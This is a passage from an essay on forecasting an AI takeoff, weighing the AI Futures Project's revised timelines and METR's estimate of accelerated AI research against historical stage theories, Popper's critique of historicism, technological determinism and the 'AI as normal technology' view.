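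However, the condition makes the forecast harder to test. If 2028 arrives without an Automated Coder, the forecasters may say either that they were wrong or that somebody slowed AI down. Companies might slow their work a little, or a government might delay one release by a few months, and people could argue for years about whether that counts. Before the group settled on the condition, readers could not have known what to argue about. The group could make the forecast easier to test by saying in advance how large a slowdown would cancel it.

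### Nineteen months of revisions

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the forecasts moved later and then earlier. The table gives median dates, except for November, when the authors said only that the milestone would likely arrive in 2027.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
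| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The superhuman coder was a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder. The Superhuman AI Researcher is harder still, because it must be good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. So in his November forecast, Lifland expected the harder milestone sooner than he had expected the easier one in his August forecast.

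In December 2025 the dates moved later, mainly because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. One reader wrote that they trusted the group somewhat less after such a large change, and asked for small predictions that people could check along the way. Kokotajlo told another reader that *AI 2027* was still "basically right" about the sequence of events, which would just take about two years longer.

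AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecast dates earlier again. It cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, after METR improved its measurements and new models kept up the fast trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he required from three years to one because he was so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With a doubling every four months, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

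The group also compared the story in *AI 2027* with actual events. In April it estimated that events were moving at about 65 percent of the story's pace, and in August at 70 to 90 percent. In the story, coding is fully automated around the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75 percent of that pace, full automation would take 1.75/0.75 ≈ 2.3 years and arrive in mid-2027.

The section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up well. The prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind was also close to the group's best estimate of seven. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. China had not merged its AI projects, as far as the group could tell, and the public was paying less attention to AI than predicted. So the forecast did better on what AI could do than on how governments and the public would respond, but which of its two endings happens depends on that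 kind of response.

A single figure for pace can also hide large misses. Second Thoughts pointed out that when the grade was 65 percent, the research speed-up from AI was only 17 percent of what the authors had predicted. Benchmark scores and data centre construction raised the average most. One of the authors replied that company revenue, which had been at 80 percent of the prediction, had since exceeded it. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research.

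### The acceleration that the model missed

In November that same speed-up appeared to be ahead of what the story had predicted. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data and about 15 members of staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

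Outsiders cannot fully check these findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The acceleration may also apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger.

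Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4 percent chance. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

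A large revision after such a surprise can be reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster puts 90 percent probability on a model that gives some event a 4 percent chance, and 10 percent on a rival model that gives it a 40 percent chance. If the event happens, the rival's probability rises to 0.04/(0.036 + 0.04), or about 53 percent, so the forecaster should now consider it the more likely of the two. Revisions in both directions are also a good sign, because a forecaster whose dates always moved the same way should have anticipated the next revision.

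The size of the revisions is harder to defend. Between April 2025 and August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation went from 2027 to late 2029 and back to 2027. Yet his August 2026 forecast put 80 percent of the probability into a period of just over three years. New evidence and new modelling choices moved his median this much in sixteen months, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than his range, and Lifland's much broader range looks safer.

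The November forecast also relies partly on the model that had just failed. Counting only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The model had given these futures a very low probability, and its developers could not yet explain why it had gone wrong. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, so the case for 2027 does not depend on the model alone, but nearly all of these extrapolations assume that a very recent trend will last.

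Zvi Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have changed their forecasts sooner. According to his *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x six weeks before METR reported. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April. Yet Mowshowitz also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. On his blog, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year somewhat below 50 percent.

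Others doubt that the acceleration carries over to ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October, the length of real tasks at OpenAI that AI could do with 80 percent success grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. This is compatible with METR's findings, since AI might be improving twice as fast on tidy problems while messy ones hold it back, but a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to handle the messy ones too.

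### Dates moved, but the order stayed

The group kept the same sequence through all these revisions: coding, then research judgement, then superintelligence. The evidence supports the beginning of that sequence, because AI now does much of the coding at the leading companies. The rest is largely an assumption of the model. Users can change how quickly each stage arrives, but no setting will produce a quite different route. Halstead mentions early results in which a Claude model already matched expert humans in research judgement on problems with checkable answers. If that holds more widely, judgement may not lag behind coding as the group assumes. Halstead also thinks the bottleneck may be whether people can trust the AI's reasoning and aims, rather than its technical skill.

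The last step, from automated research to superintelligence, is the least certain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that whether it will compound is a separate question from how soon AI can do the research. For it to compound, Davidson says, a better AI has to supply more research labour, more labour has to produce more total research effort even if the supply of chips stays fixed, and more effort has to produce a still better AI.

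METR's findings made Davidson much more confident about the first link and somewhat more confident about the third, but changed his view of the second only slightly. A doubling of speed without a shortage of chips rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but the most plausible ones were always about a later shortage. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers could not find or use them without more computing power. Davidson therefore expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he did before, but still considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

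## The view that history has no universal stages

The AI Futures Project's fixed order of milestones resembles the sequences that anthropologists and economists once proposed for whole societies. Most later anthropologists and economists abandoned those sequences because too many societies didn't fit them and because critics doubted that anyone could find a law in a history that happens only once. However, some of the critics' arguments weaken the idea that everyone takes the same route much more than the idea that everyone ends up in the same place.

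### Morgan's ladder

In *Ancient Society* (1877), the American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan divided history into seven conditions, each beginning with a technology or a way of getting food. Scholars of the time used "savagery" and "barbarism" as technical terms, but anthropologists have since dropped them.

| Condition | Begins with | Morgan's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lower Savagery | The first humans | None surviving |
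| Middle Savagery | Fishing and the use of fire | Australians, most Polynesians |
| Upper Savagery | The bow and arrow | Athapaskan peoples near Hudson Bay |
| Lower Barbarism | Pottery | Iroquois |
| Middle Barbarism | Domestic animals (Old World); irrigation with adobe or stone building (New World) | Aztecs, ancient Britons |
| Upper Barbarism | Iron smelting | Greeks of Homer's time |
| Civilization | A phonetic alphabet and written records | Ancient and modern civilized nations |

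Morgan believed that people everywhere have the same needs and the same kind of brain, so their history had run in "nearly uniform channels". He called the development of their main institutions "predetermined", within narrow limits. He thought some peoples had moved more slowly than others and so were evidence of how the rest had once lived. On this view, Europeans could learn about their remote ancestors by looking at Australians and Polynesians.

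This reasoning assumes much of what Morgan wanted to prove. Peoples living at the same time differ in their tools, and a scholar can always rank them by how many they have. That ranking describes history only if each people passed through every position below its own. Morgan had direct evidence that a few peoples had moved through two or more of the conditions, and he generalized from them to all of humanity.

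He also knew that the ladder did not fit everywhere. The two hemispheres had different plants and animals, so he accepted irrigation and building in adobe or stone as the American equivalent of keeping animals. He put the Britons a rung lower than their use of iron would suggest, because he thought neighbouring peoples had advanced the Britons' crafts far beyond their institutions. Exceptions did not matter, he wrote, as long as he could classify the principal peoples. But if a scholar may swap one marker for another, or overrule a marker after looking at a people's institutions, hardly any society can count as evidence against the ladder.

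The Polynesians are still hard to fit into Morgan's scheme. He put most of them in the second-lowest stage because they generally lacked the bow and pottery was unknown outside Tonga and Fiji. Yet when Europeans arrived, Polynesians had settled islands across thousands of kilometres of ocean. They farmed taro and yams and kept pigs, dogs and chickens. Hawaiian farmers irrigated their taro. The chiefs of the larger islands ruled many thousands of people. Domestic animals and irrigation are Morgan's markers for Middle Barbarism, three stages above where he placed the Polynesians.

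Morgan was also inconsistent about Tonga. He counted any people with pottery but no writing as barbarians, and he reported that the Tongans had pottery. But later in the same chapter he described Polynesia as being in "savagery, pure and simple", without making an exception for Tonga.

The missing technologies have ordinary explanations. Morgan valued the bow as the first deadly hunting weapon, but Polynesian islands had few large land animals to hunt. Archaeologists have since found that the Polynesians' ancestors brought pottery to Tonga and Samoa nearly three thousand years ago, and that later generations mostly stopped making it. They then built larger and more hierarchical societies without it, so the lack of pottery was not a sign of an early stage, though Morgan could not have known this.

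### Rostow's take-off

In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, the economist Walt Rostow (1959) proposed five stages for modern economies. A traditional society has limited technology and needs at least three-quarters of its workers to produce food. It then builds the preconditions for growth, including better transport, more productive farms and a capable national government. During the take-off, which lasts about two decades, a few industries grow rapidly and growth becomes self-sustaining. In the drive to maturity, the country applies modern technology to most of its resources, and in the age of high mass consumption, its people buy houses, cars and household appliances. In a book of the same name, Rostow (1960) wrote that every society could be placed in one of these five categories.

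A take-off in this sense is the start of sustained growth in one country, a much smaller event than a takeoff in AI. Rostow dated Britain's take-off to about 1783 and its maturity to 1850. He put maturity at 1900 for the United States, 1910 for Germany and France, and 1940 for Japan. Each country reached maturity about sixty years after its take-off. Rostow called this an oddity and admitted he had no evidence to explain it.

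Rostow was less of a determinist than this summary may suggest. He thought a mature society could choose to spend its wealth on social security, private consumption or power abroad, so even his last stage was one of several possible directions. In the 1920s the United States chose suburbs and cars, while before 1914 western Europe had put more into public welfare and Germany was more tempted by military power.

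Part of the trouble was how take-off was defined. Rostow wrote that a country in take-off becomes able to keep its net investment at 10 percent a year or more, but he conceded that this familiar definition was "essentially tautological". If economists identify take-offs by high investment, they cannot then present rising investment during take-offs as a finding.

According to *Coda* (2012), Rostow's later account of the dispute, the economist Simon Kuznets argued at a 1960 conference in Konstanz that no clear line separated the preconditions from the take-off. He also thought the available data were too poor to show that investment rose substantially at that point. In *Notes on the Take-Off* (1963), Kuznets regretted that Rostow had not spelled out what distinguishes modern growth from older kinds. Without those criteria, a historian who knows when a country became rich can usually label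 some event a few decades earlier as the take-off.

Rostow thought Kuznets later came to accept part of his view. In 1971 Kuznets decided that the beginning of modern growth could be dated, and his dates for eight countries were consistent with Rostow's. This supports the idea that modern growth starts fairly suddenly. It doesn't show that the eight countries first met the same preconditions, or that countries where modern growth hasn't started will ever reach it.

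In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron objected to the idea that all countries develop along the same route. Karl Marx had written that an industrial country shows a less developed one its own future. Gerschenkron considered this a half-truth. He agreed that Germany had broadly followed England, but argued that starting late makes a country develop differently.

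Fishlow (2003), in a review essay on Gerschenkron's book, explains how each latecomer found substitutes for things that Rostow regarded as preconditions. England could industrialise largely through free markets. Germany lacked capital, so it created large banks to supply it. Russia was further behind and relied on the state. The later a country started, the more it borrowed advanced technology, built large plants and concentrated on heavy industry instead of consumer goods.

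Gerschenkron still saw a "graduated pattern" in Europe, in which a country's starting point helped to predict its route. Fishlow adds that the theory explains too little about politics and about the many countries that failed to develop. But it gives a good reason not to treat the leader's history as a timetable for everyone else. The same applies to AI companies, since a follower can avoid much of the leader's work by copying published methods, or by stealing a finished model as China does in *AI 2027*.

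### Like results from unlike causes

The anthropologist Franz Boas attacked the reasoning behind universal stages in *The Limitations of the Comparative Method of Anthropology* (1896). His opponents saw similar customs among distant peoples and inferred that the customs had developed in the same way. Boas replied that the same custom can have several origins, so similar customs alone do not show a similar history.

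Boas used clans as one example. Among the Navajo, independent groups had joined to form clans, while on the North Pacific coast, growing tribes had split into them. An observer who saw only the finished clans could not tell which had happened. Similarly, artists had arrived at the same crosses and meanders by simplifying pictures of real objects, by following the demands of a technique such as weaving, by adapting symbols, or by drawing geometrical shapes from the start. Boas demanded that anthropologists work out how each case arose before they compared it with others. He thought they should presume "a variety of courses" until someone ruled out the other origins.

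He also warned against counting borrowed customs as separate evidence. If neighbouring tribes had traded or intermarried, a custom they shared might have arisen only once, so ten tribes with that custom could amount to a single case.

This is a strong argument against the view that societies must follow one path, but it may support the view that the outcome is fixed. If people formed clans both by joining together and by splitting up, neither process was necessary for clans to form. Boas thought that human psychology favoured this kind of organisation, and he accepted that laws govern the growth of culture. He objected to people who claimed to know those laws before they had studied the histories. On his reasoning, the similarities between the Aztecs and the Spanish that Barnett and colleagues cite cannot establish that humanity develops technologies "in roughly the same way", though they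 might show that some technologies are likely to appear.

### Histories written from the end

The way people write history also makes stage theories seem more plausible. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), the British historian Herbert Butterfield criticised colleagues who judged the past by how much it had helped to produce the present. For example, they credited the Protestant reformers with religious liberty because the Protestant side later came to stand for it. Butterfield pointed out that most reformers had not wanted liberty for their opponents. Liberty came out of a long conflict between Protestants and Catholics, and neither side had intended that result.

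A history that includes only the steps leading to the present will always look like a single path. Someone who traces the history of AI back from today's language models can connect them to the neural networks of the 1950s and leave out the decades in which most researchers worked on something else. Butterfield's point does not prove that the losing approaches could have won, and they may have lost because they were worse. But to show that this is why they lost, a historian has to study them as well as the approaches that succeeded.

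In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton argues that histories of technology have a related bias towards novelty, because they describe inventions when they first appear and neglect what people used. The German army used more horses in the Second World War than in the First, though textbooks associate the later war with rockets and the atomic bomb. Old technologies often spread furthest long after something newer has appeared, and people usually have several ways of doing the same job. Morgan's ladder has the same bias, because it marks each age by one new technique. A timeline of AI "firsts" has it too, so it may give the right date for a capability's first appearance and still be a poor guide to its effects.

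The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow made a much broader attack in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), rejecting the familiar story in which small, equal bands of foragers took up farming, farming led to cities, and cities required rulers. They noted that some peoples of the North American plains gave a police force real power during the bison hunt and dissolved it afterwards. The builders of Stonehenge had apparently given up growing cereals while keeping their cattle. About six thousand years ago, in what is now Ukraine, people lived in settlements of thousands, where archaeologists have found no palaces. Graeber and Wengrow concluded that people had often tried out different ways of living and moved back and forth between them.

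Some reviewers thought they had claimed too much. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah objected that a lack of evidence for rulers is weak evidence that there were none. The historian Walter Scheidel argued that, whatever people tried along the way, larger populations, states and more inequality followed farming over thousands of years in much of the world. Both sides may be right. The exceptions refute a rule that every society must follow and show that people could reverse a step, but they are compatible with a tendency that takes several millennia to prevail.

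### The regularities that remain

Later anthropologists still looked for regularities in how societies develop, as Morgan had, but dropped his single sequence of stages. In *Theory of Culture Change* (1955), Julian Steward called this approach multilinear evolution. He expected societies with similar environments and similar ways of getting food to develop along similar lines, and other societies to develop differently. He compared early civilisations in dry regions of the Old World and the New and thought irrigation helped to explain their similarities. Archaeologists have since questioned how much irrigation mattered, but Steward's theory could at least be tested this way. It tied paths of development to particular conditions, so it did not require every society to go through the same stages.

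Other researchers have tested directly for a common order. One method, Guttman scaling, checks whether societies that have a supposedly later trait also have all the earlier ones. With six traits that a society either has or lacks, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. A strict ladder allows only seven of them, from none of the traits, through the lowest one, the lowest two and so on, up to all six. The Hawaiians had domestic animals but no pottery, so their combination is one of the other 57. When Peter Peregrine, Carol Ember and Melvin Ember applied the method to archaeological cases in 2004, they found that many traits did tend to appear in a similar order.

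In 2018 Peter Turchin and colleagues analyzed a database of 414 societies from 30 regions over the past ten thousand years. They combined 51 variables into nine measures, such as population, levels of government and writing. A single dimension accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in these measures between societies. Large populations, elaborate governments and written records therefore tend to go together, which counts against the claim that history has no pattern at all.

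But traits can grow together without growing in a fixed order. One society might develop writing shortly before complex government and another shortly after, and the two would look almost the same on a chart covering ten thousand years. Many of the 414 societies also borrowed from their neighbours or inherited institutions from their predecessors, so they amount to far fewer than 414 independent cases, a problem Boas warned about. This research therefore supports the claim that societies develop in a common direction more than the claim that they go through the same stages in the same order.

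### Popper's argument

Popper's objection would apply even if the historical data were perfect. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he used "historicism" for the belief that history follows laws from which people can predict its future. His main argument against it is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
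3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.

Few people would deny the first premise, although it is itself a generalisation about how history works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that the second rests on the claim that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. A physicist who could have fully described relativity in 1890 would have discovered it then, rather than predicted its discovery.

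The conclusion is broader than the premises allow. If knowledge strongly influences history, the parts of history that depend on undiscovered knowledge are hard to predict, but other parts may not be. And a forecaster who doesn't know what researchers will discover may still have good reason to expect them to discover something that does a certain job.

Vernor Vinge in effect gave this reply in 1983, when he was surer of the singularity than of the process that would lead to it. Such predictions sometimes succeed. When biologists began the Human Genome Project in 1990, they could not know what sequence they would find, but they planned to finish in fifteen years and took thirteen. They knew the size of the task and already had methods that worked, though slowly.

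Without those advantages, predictions of results have a worse record. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. The Sun had already shown that fusion was physically possible, just as the human brain shows that general intelligence is, but there was still no fusion power station by 1975. Proof that something can exist supports the claim that people may eventually build it, but is almost no help in predicting when.

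Vinge's reply therefore supports predicting the outcome, if one accepts that superhuman intelligence is possible and that research will continue. It does not support predicting the route, so Popper's objection still applies there. Dates fall somewhere in between, and are more predictable when the remaining work resembles sequencing a genome than when it requires an idea that nobody has had. Forecasters disagree about which kind of work remains. Some expect larger versions of present systems to reach AGI, while others expect the field to need new ideas.

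### Laws and trends

Popper also accused historicists of confusing laws with trends. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes his example of a thread. If every thread of a certain kind breaks under more than one pound, and someone hangs two pounds on such a thread, it will break. The prediction combines a law about all such threads with facts about this one. A statement about a trend, by contrast, describes what has happened in a particular place and period. The trend continues only while the conditions behind it do.

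Marx, for instance, described a tendency for factories and machines to accumulate. Popper replied that we should hardly expect this to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He thought historicists failed to imagine how their favourite trend might end. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams also projected a trend forward, using what he called a "Law of Acceleration". Fisher and Severini report that Adams started from the doubling of coal extraction, later extended his law to thought, and expected the rate of progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

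Popper accepted that science can make firm predictions about the future. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, he argued, because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, so they can be confident that the conditions for their laws will still hold. Human society has none of these properties. Scientific predictions usually take the more modest form "if X happens, Y will follow."

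The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. This condition does not make the underlying trend a law, because the group's link between effective compute and capability comes from a few years of one technology and might not last even if the condition is met. Assuming stable conditions is also especially unreliable for a takeoff, because AI systems that begin to do the research themselves would change the process that produced the earlier data. The forecasters include this feedback in their model for that reason, but they have to estimate its strength for a period nobody has seen.

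Popper also argued that observing one unique process cannot reveal a law. Someone who had watched a single caterpillar, and knew nothing of others, could not predict that it would become a butterfly. Morgan and Rostow could answer that they compared many societies, as a biologist compares many caterpillars. Forecasters of an AI takeoff cannot give this answer, because they have no completed takeoff to study.

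Some philosophers think Popper claimed too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudelson argued in 1980 that Popper had not shown that laws of social development are impossible, and that Popper was wrong to say Marx had confused laws with trends. This seems fair. Popper gives good reasons to doubt anyone who claims to have found such a law, but much weaker reasons to think none exists.

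### Who has to prove what about AI

Fisher and Severini bring this debate to AI. They think the disagreement over whether AI will transform society is mostly about history and technological change, and only partly about AI itself. They divide sceptics, like transformationalists, into weak and strong. Weak sceptics are willing to make long-run predictions but expect slower growth or use different models. Strong sceptics doubt that such predictions mean much. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited an analysis of AI's effects to the next ten years.

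They think everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, openly or not, and that science cannot prove the answers:

- Can people create an intelligence that is not biological, and would they recognise it?
- Over what period can anyone sensibly make predictions about technology?
- Will technology grow exponentially, grow steadily or stagnate?

Fisher and Severini hold that anyone who says AGI is on the horizon must argue that such an intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that history will keep working much as it has, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. A strong transformationalist, they say, must be certain of all this. They conclude that transformationalists bear a high burden of proof, and that the strongest version of transformationalism relies on something closer to faith than to science.

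They doubt that surveys of experts can meet this burden. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on such surveys. But only 31 percent of the people asked replied to the more recent survey, and about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran. Many of them may have absorbed the arguments that Bostrom wanted to avoid.

Fisher and Severini's case against certainty is convincing, but their list of what a more cautious forecaster must show is too demanding. A prediction of AGI could come true in a stagnating economy if AI research alone kept advancing, so it does not require all technology to grow exponentially. A machine that can do the research could drive a takeoff whether or not its intelligence is "genuine". The question about growth is also no longer wholly philosophical. After Fisher and Severini wrote in January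 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and this kind of evidence should change people's answers.

A sceptic who says that AGI will not arrive before 2050 is also making a prediction about decades of research, and cannot defend it just by pointing out that prediction is hard. Stronger claims need more evidence. The claim that AGI might arrive by 2030 needs little, while the claim that it definitely will or won't needs a great deal.

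### Stages or definitions

AI forecasters often use sequences of stages, which may be theories of development or only sets of labels. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI based on the percentage of skilled adults a system outperforms. An "Expert" system reaches at least the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" at least the 99th. Any system that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one, so the order is true by definition and can't be used to predict how AI will develop. Progress could stop at any level or skip one.

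OpenAI began to use a different set of levels in 2024: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. The meanings of these words don't require an AI to act on its own for long periods before it can make a discovery. If the company means that AI will develop in this order, it has proposed a stage theory that events could prove wrong.

The AI Futures Project's sequence is partly a matter of definition and partly a causal theory. AI research is one of the tasks at which a superintelligence must excel, so by definition superintelligence could hardly arrive before AI was able to do that research. But this doesn't mean that AI must first take over the research and then use it to build superintelligence. Human researchers might build a system that reached both milestones at once, or AI might take over the research and then run out of chips or ideas. The claim that each stage quickly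 produces the next is a causal one that only evidence can support.

The prediction that AI will master coding before research judgement can also be tested against evidence, such as the early results on Claude's judgement that Halstead mentions. If a company has AI that chooses experiments better than its best scientists but still needs human engineers to finish the code, the predicted order will have been wrong, even if superintelligence arrives on the date the group gave.

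## The view that societies shape which path is taken

Even if history has no laws, a society might follow a fixed path because its machines leave it little choice. In "Do Machines Make History?" (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner asked whether inventions come in a fixed order and whether they determine what kind of society people live in.

Heilbroner thought technologies arrive in a largely fixed order. He wrote that the steam mill followed the hand mill because technology has "one and only one grand avenue of advance". He pointed out that inventors often reach the same result at about the same time, that nobody skips far ahead, and that experts can often foresee the next step. Each advance requires both knowledge and an industry that can make the parts. James Watt could not build a good steam engine until John Wilkinson found a way to bore an accurate cylinder.

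Heilbroner was more cautious about what machines do to society. Machines influence how people live, since a factory needs a different workforce from a workshop, and closer supervision. But people also decide how much to spend on invention, and on what. Heilbroner concluded that technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and drives social change, fits the period of capitalism best, because people had let technical change loose before they had institutions able to guide it. On this view, determinism is true mainly because institutions are weak, and it could become less true if they improved. Barnett and colleagues leave less room for institutions to make a difference, because they also rely on physical limits.

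### Who decides which bicycle is better

In "The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts" (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker rejected the idea that technology develops along a single path. They argued that people may not agree on what "working" means until one design has won, which is a problem for historians' common explanation that a design succeeded because it worked best. They proposed that historians identify the groups who care about a product, ask what problem each group wants it to solve, and trace how the groups settle on one design.

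They used the bicycle as their main example. In the 1870s the leading design had pedals fixed to a huge front wheel, so a bigger wheel meant a faster ride. Athletic young men liked it, partly because it was dangerous. It was unsafe or unusable for older riders and women in long skirts. In 1888 John Boyd Dunlop introduced the air tyre to reduce vibration, which sporting cyclists did not consider a problem. They came to value the tyre for its speed instead, after riders using it began to win races. The low "safety" bicycle, with a chain and two wheels of similar size, took about nineteen years to become the standard.

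A determinist could also explain the bicycle's history. A 28-inch wheel that turns twice for each turn of the pedals carries the rider as far as a 56-inch wheel that turns once. When manufacturers could make good chains, they could offer a bicycle that was as fast as the high-wheeler and much safer, and most bicycles since then have followed that design. The case shows that users influenced which features makers worked on and how long it took to settle on a design, but it is poor evidence that another society would have kept the high-wheeler.

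The political theorist Langdon Winner raised a different objection in 1993. He argued that historians who study only the groups who took part in a design leave out people who had no say in it and learn little about the design's effects. This is a serious gap for anyone applying the method to AI, because most of the people AI will affect have no part in building it.

### Why competition makes determinism truer on a large scale

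The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in "On Technological Determinism" (2015) that both camps can be right, because they study different scales. Someone who watches one company for five years sees people argue and change their minds. Someone who looks at whole continents over thousands of years sees farming, states and metal weapons spread almost everywhere. Dafoe explained the difference with a mechanism that he called military-economic adaptationism. It works like this:

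1. Companies, armies and states differ in the technologies they adopt and in how they organise themselves to use them.
2. Some of these combinations bring more wealth or military power than others.
3. Groups with less power lose wars or customers, or copy their rivals to avoid losing.
4. The combinations that bring power therefore spread, whether or not anyone likes them.

Everyone in this account is free to choose, yet the overall result can be close to fixed. Suppose two hypothetical countries have economies of equal size, both growing at 2 percent a year, and one adopts a technology that raises its growth to 3 percent. That country has 52 percent of their combined output after ten years and 88 percent after 200 years. A historian looking back over the two centuries might call this result inevitable, even though the difference was hardly noticeable in the first decade.

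Copying can make this much faster. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, its leaders built railways, modern factories and a conscript army within a few decades, largely because they feared colonisation.

Competition selects for power, and gaining power may not make people better off. Early farmers were often shorter and less healthy than foragers, but farming fed many more people on the same land, and farmers took over most of it. Dafoe's mechanism therefore supports Barnett and colleagues' prediction that a very useful technology will spread, but not their view that the results will be good.

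The mechanism is also weaker if competition is mild, if rivals agree to limit it, or if several designs produce the same power. In the last case, competition may determine the outcome but not the route to it. The mechanism also needs time. A two-year takeoff might end before competition had eliminated anyone, so it would belong to the small scale, where individual decisions matter. A determinist can reply that leaders copy rivals before being beaten by them, as Japan's leaders did. But those leaders are then responding to what they expect their rivals to do, and they can be wrong about that.

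### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject technological determinism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for AI Snake Oil, their newsletter at the time. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world but left people in control of them. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, deciding to adopt those products, and spreading them through society. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect the largest economic effects to take decades even if AI improves quickly.

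One of those limits is safety. Narayanan and Kapoor had examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex systems can fail in ways their developers do not notice. A tool from the health-software company Epic seemed to predict sepsis accurately in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly repeating doctors' diagnoses.

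Learning from the real world can also be slow. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand road testing only as far as safety allowed. Habits are another limit. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users, while the boldest ones set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but doctors can use a chatbot without asking anyone. The most important users for a takeoff are the AI companies, which face little regulation, know how to use their own models and have a strong incentive to do so. Alexander also doubted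 that the history of self-driving cars shows a real limit on how fast AI can progress. Teenagers learn to drive in months, so the delay may only show that AI learned inefficiently.

*ai is not normal technology* (2026) adds that gradual effects would not make AI a normal technology, because even a technology unlike any other might start slowly.

The two sides disagree about how quickly people are adopting AI now. Alexander cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A September 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology cites a survey in which about 12 percent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. The questions probably differed. The guide also cautions against inferring much from ChatGPT's fast early growth, since it apparently took about another year to grow from 100 million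 users to 200 million. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day.

These figures are good evidence against a sudden transformation of the whole economy, but much weaker evidence against a takeoff inside a few companies, which could begin while most people were still ignoring the best models. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design, so self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence. In the guide they thought the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, but admitted they were more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it. METR's findings at Anthropic in October 2026 made recursive self-improvement look closer, although people still direct the research there.

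In 2026 Narayanan repeated the main forecast, telling Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that the transformation would still take decades. He said that AI now writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides their work into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something a person can answer for. If AI wrote all the code instantly and nothing else changed, engineers could finish only 1.5 times as many projects. Mounk asked what would stop AI from taking over the other two parts within three, five or ten years. This is a fair objection, because a limit that depends on people wanting a human to be responsible will last only as long as they want that.

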